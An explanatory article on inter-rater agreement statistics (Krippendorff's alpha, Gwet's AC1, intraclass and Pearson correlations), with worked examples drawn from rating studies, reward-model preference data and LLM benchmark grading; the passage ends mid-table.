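# Inter-rater agreement for subjective ratings: Krippendorff's alpha, intraclass and Pearson correlation, and what low agreement means for models

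## Ratings, raters and the parts of a score

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same things independently give them the same scores. Researchers measure it when they rely on several people's judgments of something no instrument can measure, such as how creative a drawing is, how trustworthy a face looks or how helpful an answer is. Three statistics are commonly used: Krippendorff's alpha, the intraclass correlation and Pearson's correlation. They can give quite different values for the same ratings, depending on how they treat the parts that make up each score.

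Ratings can be laid out in a table. Each row is an item, meaning one thing that people rate, such as a drawing or a model's answer. Each column is a rater, and each cell holds the score that rater gave that item. Ideally every rater scores every item, but ratings cost money and raters get tired, so most real tables have gaps. The gaps were planned in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). All ten physicians marked the answers to a core of 200 medical questions, while two physicians marked the answers to each of the other 3,600, and the tenth physician also marked those where the two left no majority. Other tables are almost empty. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed a website on which biomedical experts recommend published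 papers. The data contained 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges. A full table would have about 2.4 billion cells, so roughly one cell in ten thousand was filled.

AI developers use such tables as training labels, from which a model learns to predict what people would say. They also use them to score models, and sometimes one table serves both purposes. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) had 14 language models turn a given starting shape into an original drawing, and asked members of the public to rate the results, along with 300 drawings by humans, for creativity and recognizability. Twelve people rated each of 3,000 drawings, giving 72,000 ratings across the two qualities. The study used the averages to rank the models and to train a program that predicts how creative people will find a drawing. Each rater saw a batch of 30 drawings, 1% of the total.

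A third use is preference data, where the item is a pair of answers and the score records which one the rater prefers and how strongly. Developers train a "reward model" on these scores and use its output to guide the training of a language model. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 such items, each scored by three to five annotators from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better). They report agreement of 0.89 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect, but they computed it after keeping only the three closest scores for each item and discarding items on which those three lay more than two points apart. The 0.89 is therefore weak evidence of how far the annotators agreed before this filtering.

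When human judgments are the standard for scoring a model, disagreement among the raters affects the measurement. For *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, experts compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Whether 66% is good depends a great deal on why the experts disagreed with each other the other 29% of the time.

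### What goes into one rating

Statisticians treat a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater offset + item-by-rater interaction + momentary error

Imagine a village show where judges score cakes from 1 to 7. The overall mean is the average score over all cakes and judges, say 4. It reflects the scale and the general quality of the cakes, and it contributes the same amount to every score.

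The item effect is how far judges in general rate a cake above or below that mean. A very good coffee cake might have an item effect of +1.5. People usually collect ratings to measure this effect.

The rater offset is how much higher or lower a judge tends to score everything than other judges do. A slightly severe judge might have an offset of −0.5, which applies to every cake he tastes.

The item-by-rater interaction is this judge's response to this cake beyond his general severity. He dislikes coffee, so he takes another 1.5 points off the coffee cake, though his colleagues don't. The interaction is stable, because he would dislike the cake again next year, and it doesn't feel like error to him.

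Momentary error is the part of a score that would not repeat if the same person rated the same item again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which treats the labelling of training data as a form of measurement, lists fatigue, distraction and hunger among the causes of this error. It gives the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but may answer two hours when first surveyed and four when surveyed again. Our judge is hungry when he reaches the coffee cake and gives it half a point more than he otherwise would.

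The sum is 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 4, so the judge has given a very good cake an average score. The parts can't be recovered from that one score, but the table can be used to estimate two of them. The average of a row, taken over many judges, estimates the item effect, and the average of a column estimates the rater offset.

A severe rater who scores every item lowers all the averages equally and leaves their order unchanged, but when ratings are missing, the severity lowers only the items that rater saw and can change the order. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender dealt with this by rescaling each rater's scores to a common mean and spread before averaging them. This works as long as the raters' batches were of similar quality. A rater who was given 30 poor drawings and scored them fairly will look severe, and rescaling will raise scores that should have stayed low.

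If the parts vary independently, their variances (the usual measure of spread) add up to the variance of the ratings, so we can calculate each part's share. Ward and colleagues did this for their 12,649 judges. Differences in severity between judges made up 26% of the variance, differences between papers made up 18%, and interaction and momentary error together made up the other 56%. Ward and colleagues then let each judge give different weight to six features of a paper, which they derived from tags such as "New Finding" and "Good for Teaching". In this analysis, judges' severity and weightings made up 61% of the variance, while the papers and the journals that published them made up 7%. They call differences in severity "level noise" and differences in weighting "pattern noise", terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise is a form of the interaction described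 above. The judge who rated a paper also chose its tags, so the six features partly reflect the judge's reading and not the paper alone.

### Why one score per cell is not enough

If the judge tastes the coffee cake only once, his dislike of coffee (interaction) and his hunger (momentary error) both affect the same score, and no calculation can separate them. He has to score the same cake again to distinguish the interaction, which recurs, from the momentary error, which changes.

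The same limit holds when the raters are machines. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested every combination of model, prompt template and answer format, but had only one observation for each. It therefore reports that its highest-order interaction cannot be separated from residual error.

In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) had each participant rate 84 voices or 84 faces on one quality, such as age or trustworthiness, and then rate all 84 again in a new random order. The repeated ratings let the researchers separate a listener's stable taste in voices from inconsistency. However, the whole task took five to ten minutes, so a mood that lasted the session would count as taste, and raters who remembered their first answers would appear more consistent than they are.

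A longer interval between ratings is a stricter test of a rater's consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of which of two model answers people prefer, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but we can hardly expect different people to agree with each other more often than these participants agreed with themselves.

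Some ambiguity remains even with a second score. *Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of how people rate artworks, points out that a rater with a high offset may simply use the top of the scale, or may find all the pictures livelier than other people do. The ratings look identical either way. Lavan and Sutherland cautiously counted only the interaction as personal taste.

### Agreement, consistency, reliability and validity

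People often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, which causes mistakes. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, who are preparing new reporting guidelines, distinguish the two in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (2026). Agreement is the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability is how well a measurement can tell items apart, expressed as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items.

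Consistency, which falls between them, is how closely raters match in the order and spacing of their scores, regardless of each rater's overall level. If one teacher always gives ten marks fewer than another, their scores are perfectly consistent even though they never agree.

The difference between agreement and consistency also applies to reliability, which depends on whether rater offset counts as error. In the website data of Ward and colleagues, papers account for 18% of the variance, so reliability is 0.18 if everything else counts as error. Excluding the judges' severity from the total raises reliability to 18/74, or 0.24.

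Reliability also depends on how much the items differ. Judges on that website recommend papers, and the lowest rating they can give is "Good". If the same judges had also rated bad papers, the items would have differed more, and reliability would have been higher even if no one had judged more carefully. A low figure can therefore mean that the raters are inconsistent, or only that the items are similar.

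Validity is whether the scores capture the quality they are supposed to capture, and raters can agree without their scores being valid. Ten people may all say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Artstein and Poesio, in their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Listeners may well agree on which voices sound trustworthy, but Lavan and Sutherland note that nobody can accurately judge trustworthiness from the sound of a voice. In the sum above, a mistake that all raters share becomes part of the item effect, where it can't be distinguished from the item's true quality. No agreement statistic can detect such a mistake, because it causes no disagreement, so finding it takes evidence from outside the table.

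Single-rater reliability is the reliability of one typical rater's score. The panel mean, the average of several raters' scores for an item, is usually far more reliable because the raters' separate errors partly cancel while the item effect stays. If the item effect has a variance of 1 and all the other parts together have a variance of 3, one rating has a reliability of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging the scores of 12 raters reduces the variance of the other parts to 3/12 = 0.25, so the mean has a reliability of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

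Those figures are close to real ones. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender report 0.25 for individual raters' creativity scores and 0.80 for the mean of 12 raters, though they use a different coefficient for each. Both figures describe the same table of ratings, which would seem nearly worthless if only the first were quoted and solid if only the second were. The mean of the twelve is a good guide to how creative a drawing seems to people in general, even though any single rater is a poor one.

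### Two pairs of raters

Two small tables show how measures of agreement can give different results. In each, raters A and B score five items on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Item | Offset table: A | Offset table: B | Scatter table: A | Scatter table: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In the offset table, B scores every item one point higher than A does. In the scatter table, A and B have the same average, 3, but B ranks items 1 and 2 in the opposite order from A, and does the same with items 4 and 5. Which pair agrees better?

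The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of items on which two raters give the same score. A and B never match in the offset table, so their agreement is 0%. In the scatter table they match only on item 3, so it is 20%, which is better agreement by this measure.

Percent agreement is a poor measure here because the offset pair rank all five items in the same order, with the same spacing. Anyone who knew of B's habit could subtract one point from each of B's scores and make the two columns match. No such correction exists for the scatter pair, who disagree about which items are better. Percent agreement also ignores the size of a miss. If B had given every item in the offset table a 7, the result would still have been 0%.

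Percent agreement also doesn't account for chance. Artstein and Poesio show that two people choosing at random between two categories will agree half the time, and with three categories a third of the time. If 95% of the items belong in one category, and both raters use it that often but at random, they will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed 90% is worse than chance. In *GDPval*, if experts could only choose between two pieces of work in each comparison, random choices would agree 50% of the time. The experts' 71% agreement would then be 21 points above chance and the automated grader's 66% would be 16 points above, which is a larger relative gap than the raw percentages suggest.

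Whether the offset pair is better depends on how the scores are used. The offset is harmless for ranking the items, but it is a real disagreement when a score is compared with a fixed threshold. If a score of 5 earns a prize, for example, B awards two prizes in the offset table and A awards one, even though the two raters are perfectly consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, the intraclass correlation and Pearson's correlation differ in how they treat the offset.

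## Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much any two ratings in the table differ. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it for content analysis, in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, speeches and similar material into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

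alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do, the observed disagreement, is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. De, the expected disagreement, is the average difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole table. When raters always agree, Do is 0 and alpha is 1. When two ratings of the same drawing differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random, Do equals De and alpha is 0. An alpha of 0.6 therefore means that raters disagree 40% as much as they would by chance, not that they agree on 60% of the items.

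### Two raters and ten items

In Krippendorff's simplest example, Meg and Owen each judge ten items as 0 or 1.

| Meg's rating | Owen's rating | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items. To compute alpha, we first build a coincidence matrix, which counts every pair of ratings of the same item in both orders. Item 1 is counted once as (0, 1) and once as (1, 0), and item 2 is counted twice as (1, 1). We count both orders because alpha treats raters as interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which rating came from Meg and which from Owen.

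| | 0 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The matches lie on the diagonal. The other two cells hold 8 of the 20 entries, so Do = 8/20 = 0.400.

De is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the 20, without replacement, differ. The chance of drawing a 0 and then a 1 is 14/20 × 6/19, and the chance of drawing them in the other order is the same. De is therefore 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19) = 0.442, and alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095.

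Alpha is very low here because Meg and Owen agree 60% of the time, which is barely more than the 56% expected for two ratings drawn at random from all of theirs. Chance agreement is that high because most of the ratings are 0. Of the five items that either of them rated 1, they agreed on one.

The second draw is from 19 slips instead of 20, which raises alpha slightly in small samples. If Meg and Owen had shown the same pattern over 1,000 items, alpha would have been 0.048, about half its value here. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, object that this correction favors small samples over large ones. It does, but the effect quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows. With two raters and 100 items, the correction adds at most 0.005 to any alpha above zero.

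### More raters and missing ratings

Krippendorff's larger example has four raters, 12 items and five possible values. Seven of the 48 ratings are missing.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – | 3 |
| Rater C | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
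| Rater D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | – |

An item with m ratings has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so four ratings make 12 pairs and two ratings make 2. If every pair counted equally, an item with four ratings would have six times the influence of an item with two. Krippendorff weights each pair by 1/(m − 1), so that an item adds m to the matrix, one for each of its ratings.

Item 2, for example, has the ratings 2, 2, 3 and 2. They form six pairs of matching 2s, three pairs of 2 and 3, and three of 3 and 2. Each pair has a weight of 1/3, so the item adds 2 to the diagonal and 1 to each of the two mismatch cells. On item 6 all four raters differ, and each of the 12 pairs adds 1/3 to a different cell. Item 12 has a single rating, which forms no pair and drops out. That leaves 40 ratings:

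| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 10 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 40 |

The cells off the diagonal add up to 8, so Do = 8/40 = 0.200. Drawing slips from a hat, as before, gives De = 0.779, so alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.779 = 0.743.

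One of the main arguments for alpha is that it can be computed when some ratings are missing. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard coefficient for content analysis partly because none of the alternatives they reviewed could handle missing ratings. They also wanted a coefficient that works for any number of raters and any type of scale.

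Alpha can't use an item that has only one rating, though. The website where biomedical experts recommend papers had so few ratings that at least three quarters of its papers must have had only one. Why ratings are missing also matters, because if raters skip the items they find hard, the remaining ratings will agree more than a full set would have.

### Choosing the scale

The calculation so far treats any mismatch as total disagreement. This is reasonable when the values are names, such as "sport" and "politics", but it ignores information when they are scores, since a 6 and a 7 are closer than a 1 and a 7. Krippendorff weights each pair, in both Do and De, by a squared difference that depends on the type of scale. The four main versions work as follows on the table above, where c and k are the two values in a pair.

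| Scale | Squared difference between c and k | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (names) | 0 if they match, 1 if not | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal (ranks) | (number of ratings from c to k, counting half of those at each end)² | 121 | 900 | 56.25 | 0.815 |
| Interval (equal steps) | (c − k)² | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.849 |
| Ratio (equal steps from a true zero) | ((c − k)/(c + k))² | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.797 |

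The ordinal version treats two ranks as far apart if many ratings fall between them, and it also counts half the ratings at each of the two ranks. The table contains nine 1s and thirteen 2s, so the distance between 1 and 2 is 4.5 + 6.5 = 11, which is squared to give 121. The large numbers in the ordinal row don't affect alpha, because Do and De are in the same units, which cancel.

The interval version gives the highest value because these raters usually differ by only one point when they disagree about an item. The average squared gap between their mismatched ratings is 2.2, compared with 3.7 for mismatched ratings drawn at random. The raters therefore disagree both less often and by smaller amounts than chance would produce, and nominal alpha accounts only for how often they disagree. The ratio version gives a lower value than the interval version because it measures a gap relative to the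 size of the scores. The step from 1 to 2 counts more than five times as much as the step from 3 to 4, and many of these raters' disagreements are at the low end of the scale.

The choice of scale can matter much more than it does here. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rate how each portrayed the challenger, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Nominal alpha was 0.477, ratio alpha 0.662, interval alpha 0.757 and ordinal alpha 0.760. Someone could compute all four and report the largest, so researchers should choose the scale by what the scores mean, before they see the results. For creativity rated from 1 to 7, nominal alpha ignores the order of the scores, and ratio alpha assumes a true zero, which creativity doesn't have. Interval and ordinal alpha are both defensible, and they differ by less than 0.04 in these two examples.

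### Offsets and negative values

In the offset table of the previous section, rater B scores every item one point higher than rater A, so the interval version of Do is 1. De for those ten scores is 5, so alpha is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. In the scatter table, the raters differ by one point on four items and agree on the fifth, so Do is 0.8. De is 4.44, and alpha is 0.82.

The two values are nearly equal, although only the offset pair's disagreement would be easy to correct. Alpha treats a rater's offset like any other disagreement. If B rated every item two points higher than A, alpha would fall to 0.40, even though the two raters would still rank and space the items identically. Someone who only wants to rank items could see that 0.40 and discard ratings that would serve that purpose.

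Alpha can also be negative. If we treat the scores in the offset table as names, the raters never match, while 9% of pairs drawn at random from all the scores would, so nominal alpha is −0.10. Krippendorff attributes values below zero to sampling error and systematic disagreement. A value just below zero is usually no different from zero, especially with few items, but a strongly negative value needs an explanation. For instance, if two raters gave opposite answers to all ten of Meg and Owen's items, alpha would be −0.90, probably because one of them had misread the instructions.

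### How precise is one value?

An alpha computed from a sample of items is an estimate that varies from sample to sample. No exact formula for its distribution exists, so Hayes and Krippendorff use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing repeatedly from the observed data. Their election table contains 159 ratings, which form 239 pairs within articles. Their program draws 239 pairs at random from these, computes alpha and repeats this 10,000 times. The original estimate was 0.760, and the middle 95% of the bootstrap results ran from 0.708 to 0.808.

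The same 10,000 values show how likely alpha is to fall below a required minimum. Of these values, 1.25% were below 0.70 and 94.7% were below 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this probability more useful than a test of whether alpha is above zero, since agreement can easily be better than chance while the data are still too unreliable to use.

Their confidence interval is probably too narrow. One unusual rating affects every pair it belongs to, so the pairs from one article aren't independent, and drawing them separately overstates the amount of independent data. Drawing whole articles would avoid this.

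Gwet's *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2015) uses his own formula instead of the bootstrap to calculate an interval for the four-rater table. The nominal alpha is 0.743, with an interval of 0.42–1 that allows for other items the same four people might have rated. Allowing for the choice of raters as well widens the interval to 0.31–1. With 12 items, the data can't distinguish poor agreement from perfect agreement, and the differences between the four scales are small compared with these intervals.

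### The dispute over rare labels

Suppose two raters label 100 items "yes" or "no" and agree on 95 of them. Alpha depends heavily on which labels they agreed on, as the following cases show. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient.

| Both "no" | Both "yes" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 47 | 5 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 94 | 1 | 5 | 95% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
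| 95 | 0 | 5 | 95% | −0.02 | 0.95 |

Do is 0.05 in every row. In the first row the labels are almost evenly divided, so two random labels would differ half the time and De is 0.50. In the second row only 7 of the 200 labels are "yes", so two random labels would differ 6.8% of the time, and the raters' 5% is not much better than chance.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this kind of result a paradox in 1990, writing about Cohen's kappa, an older chance-corrected coefficient for two raters. In Gwet's summary of their case, kappa can be low despite high agreement when the agreement expected by chance is also high, and raters who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than raters who use them at the same rate. Gwet says both paradoxes extend to alpha.

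The first clearly does, but the second affects alpha less. Meg chose 1 twice and Owen chose it four times, and their kappa is 0.09. If each had chosen it three times, with the same number of matches, kappa would have fallen to 0.05, even though the raters would have been more alike in how often they chose 1. Alpha would have stayed at 0.095 because it pools everyone's ratings before estimating chance agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for the same reason.

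Gwet argues that the usual correction overstates chance. It treats all the ratings as if people might have made them at random, when in practice raters know what to say about most items and guess only at the hard ones. With two labels, guessers agree half the time. AC1 therefore needs an estimate of how often raters guess, and takes it from how evenly they use the labels. With p as the share of "yes" labels:

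expected agreement = 1/2 × p(1 − p)/(1/4) = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The fraction p(1 − p)/(1/4) is 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 as one label becomes more dominant. In the second row of the table, p is 0.035, expected agreement is 0.068, and AC1 is 0.88/0.93 = 0.95.

AC1 removes the paradox, but it assumes that raters who mostly give the same label are rarely guessing. The two raters described earlier, who label at random but use one category 95% of the time, agree on 90.5% of items. Their alpha will be about 0, which seems right, but their AC1 will be 0.90. Gwet could answer that real raters don't behave like this, but bored raters working through thousands of items that are nearly all "no" might come fairly close.

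In 2013, Zhao, Liu and Deng extended the criticism to 22 coefficients, 18 of which adjust for chance, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. According to *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, a later paper from the critics' side, they found that every coefficient makes unrealistic assumptions about raters and that alpha makes the most. Krippendorff replied that they had been "led astray by strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language".

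His more substantial answer is that ratings with almost no variation can't show whether raters can tell items apart. In the second row of the table, at least one rater said "yes" to six items, and both said it to only one of them. Those six items are the only evidence that these raters can recognise a "yes". If they had agreed on "yes" for one of the five disputed items, alpha would have risen from 0.26 to 0.48. The same change in the first row would have raised it from 0.90 to 0.92.

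Feng and Zhao respond that the paradox persists even in data with enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria. They are right on this point. If the second row described 100,000 items in the same proportions, there would be thousands of "yes" labels, and alpha would still be 0.26. Lack of information explains why a low alpha is uncertain in a small sample, but not why it is low. To explain that, Krippendorff has to rely on his other claim, that raters who agree on so few of the "yes" items really are bad at telling the items apart.

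### Tests against known answers

Researchers can test the coefficients experimentally if they know the right answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and how evenly the correct answers were spread.

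The researchers measured chance agreement from the raters' mistakes. They designed the bars so that people would guess only between the longest and the second longest, and two people who are guessing should agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one. Chance agreement is therefore twice the rate at which raters agreed on a wrong answer. They subtracted this from raw agreement to get what they call true reliability. In the table below, r² is the share of the variation in true reliability that each measure accounts for, and the last two columns give averages for the evenly divided and the most lopsided sessions.

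| Measure | r² with true reliability | Average, all sessions | Answers split 50:50 | Answers split 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | – | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Alpha | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

These results look terrible for alpha, but the study's definition of true reliability favored raw agreement. The researchers defined it as raw agreement minus a correction that averaged 0.13, so raw agreement was bound to follow it closely. Two of the researchers, Feng and Zhao, are also long-standing critics of alpha, and the team asks others to replicate the work. AC1 succeeded, but not for the reason Gwet gives, since its estimate of chance agreement accounted for less than 8% of the variation in observed chance agreement. Alpha's estimate was worse, because it tended to be high when real chance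 agreement was low.

The fall in alpha from 0.37 to 0.04 is harder to dismiss, because the raters were equally good in both conditions and only the mix of items changed. This is a serious fault if a coefficient is meant to grade raters.

When one label is rare, alpha and AC1 can move in opposite directions even if the raters are as accurate as before. Consider two raters who each get 95% of items right, whatever the correct label, and make their mistakes independently. If 500 of 1,000 items are truly "yes", the raters will agree on 90.5% of them, and alpha and AC1 will both be 0.81. If only 10 are truly "yes", they will still agree on 90.5%, but each will label about 59 items "yes", and about five in six of those labels will be wrong. Alpha drops to 0.14, while AC1 rises to 0.89.

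The raters are just as skilled the second time, but their "yes" labels have become nearly useless. This matters to anyone training a program to find the "yes" items, and alpha is the only one of the two coefficients that reflects it. Krippendorff therefore seems right about labels meant to tell items apart, though the critics also seem right that a low alpha on a rare label doesn't prove the raters were careless. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching text, similarly cautions that kappa depends on the true share of items in each category.

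The critics haven't agreed on a replacement. A simulation study, *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* (2013), found that Maxwell's RE, a coefficient from 1970, did better than both alpha and AC1. With two labels, RE assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so it would be 0.81 for both sets of 1,000 items. Hayes and Krippendorff regard RE as a minor variation on an older coefficient called S, which came slightly behind AC1 in the bar experiment. They object to S because researchers can inflate it by adding categories that nobody uses. Alpha remains the usual choice in communication research and kappa in other fields, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), despite a growing number of complaints since 2013.

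### Rare behaviours in chatbots

AI researchers meet this problem when they ask people to look for something that models seldom do. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as claiming to have had a childhood. Language models labelled the chatbots' messages for these behaviours. To check the labels against human judgment, the researchers had 37 professional raters look at 924 messages, with three people marking each behaviour as present or absent.

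Of the 13 behaviours that people rated, explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user had the highest raw agreement (95.6%) and the lowest alpha (0.10). Ibrahim and colleagues attribute such results to imbalance in the data, since most behaviours were absent far more often than present.

We can estimate how large the imbalance was from the reported raw agreement and alpha. If the percentages are averages over pairs of raters, then Do is 1 minus raw agreement, and dividing it by 1 − alpha gives De. With two labels, De is nearly 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of ratings that said "present". For references to a relationship, De is 0.0443/0.899 = 0.049, so p is about 2.5%. From p and alpha we can also calculate how often a second rater would confirm a first rater's "present". The last two columns below are calculated this way.

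| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Alpha | Ratings that said "present" | "Present" confirmed by a second rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to a relationship with the user | 95.6% | 0.10 | about 2.5% | about 12% |
| Claim to a personal history | 87.5% | 0.62 | about 21% | about 70% |
| Empathy | 55.6% | 0.11 | about half | about 55% |

Ratings of empathy and of references to a relationship have almost the same alpha, but for different reasons. Raters were evenly divided over whether messages showed empathy, and a second rater agreed with the first little more often than chance. There were plenty of examples, so the low alpha reflects real disagreement about what counts as empathy, which a clearer definition might reduce.

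Raters agreed 95.6% of the time on references to a relationship, but they would have agreed 95.1% of the time by answering at random and saying "present" equally rarely. They may have understood the definition differently, or may have made occasional slips that obscured the few real cases. The statistics don't show which explanation is right. Ibrahim and colleagues sensibly included extra examples of rare behaviours in the sample, but this behaviour needed many more.

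The imbalance also affects the check on the language models. On references to a relationship, the models' precision was between 0.99 and 1.00. Precision here is the share of a model's "present" labels, and of its "absent" labels, that match the human majority, averaged according to how common each label was. By the same arithmetic as above, at least two of the three raters said "present" for fewer than 1% of the messages. A program that always answered "absent" would therefore match the human majority on more than 99% of them, so these scores are very weak evidence that the models can recognise the behaviour.

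## The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items, so it measures reliability directly. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced it as a relative of Pearson's correlation. Researchers now usually calculate it by analysis of variance, a method that divides the spread of the ratings between items, raters and whatever is left over. Its general form is:

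ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

The common versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC) differ in what they count as error and in whether they describe one rating or the average of several. These choices can affect the ICC more than the ratings themselves do. For example, one small table discussed below gives ICCs from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on the version.

### Four mean squares

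The calculation starts from four measures of spread called mean squares, shown below for n items and k raters. The last two columns give their values for the two pairs of raters from earlier: the offset pair, where B scores every item one point higher than A, and the scatter pair, who have the same average but order some items differently.

| Mean square | How to calculate it | What it estimates | Offset table | Scatter table |
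|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR (items) | k × the variance of the item averages | k × item variance + residual variance | 5 | 4.5 |
| MSC (raters) | n × the variance of the rater averages | n × rater variance + residual variance | 2.5 | 0 |
| MSW (within items) | the variance of each item's ratings, averaged over items | rater variance + residual variance | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| MSE (residual) | the sum of squared residuals, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1) | residual variance | 0 | 0.5 |

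The letters R and C stand for the rows and columns of the table. Rater variance is the variance of the raters' offsets. A residual is what remains of a rating after we subtract the item's average and the rater's offset. The residual variance therefore combines interaction and momentary error, which we can't separate with only one score per cell. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) derive the relations in the third column in *Intraclass correlation*.

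MSR contains some residual variance because item averages would differ a little even if all the items were equally good, so we estimate the item variance by subtracting MSE from MSR and dividing by k. For the offset table, this gives (5 − 0)/2 = 2.5. Similarly, the rater variance is (2.5 − 0)/5 = 0.5, and the residual variance is 0. Items account for 2.5 of the total variance of 3, or 83%.

### Six forms for three designs

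Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the intraclass correlation. Most researchers still use Shrout and Fleiss's labels for these forms, such as ICC(2,1). The first number in the brackets indicates the study design. The second is 1 for the reliability of a single rating and k for the reliability of the average of k ratings.

| Design | Single rating | Average of k ratings |
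|---|---|---|
| Different raters for each item | ICC(1,1) = (MSR − MSW) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSW) | ICC(1,k) = (MSR − MSW) / MSR |
| A random sample of raters, who all rate every item | ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n) | ICC(2,k) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (MSC − MSE)/n) |
| These raters only, who all rate every item | ICC(3,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1)MSE) | ICC(3,k) = (MSR − MSE) / MSR |

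ICC(1,1) suits many crowdsourced datasets, where each item goes to whichever workers are available. The "first rater" of one item and the "first rater" of the next are different people, so a column average doesn't describe any one rater, and the formula doesn't use it. ICC(2,1) suits a study in which five teachers mark every essay and the researcher wants to know how well teachers in general would agree. ICC(3,1) applies if those same five teachers will also do all the future marking.

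The next table applies the formulas to the offset and scatter tables and to an example from Shrout and Fleiss, in which four raters score six items. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation*, a chapter of a handbook on rater agreement, reprints the scores from that example.

| | ICC(1,1) | ICC(2,1) | ICC(3,1) | ICC(1,k) | ICC(2,k) | ICC(3,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
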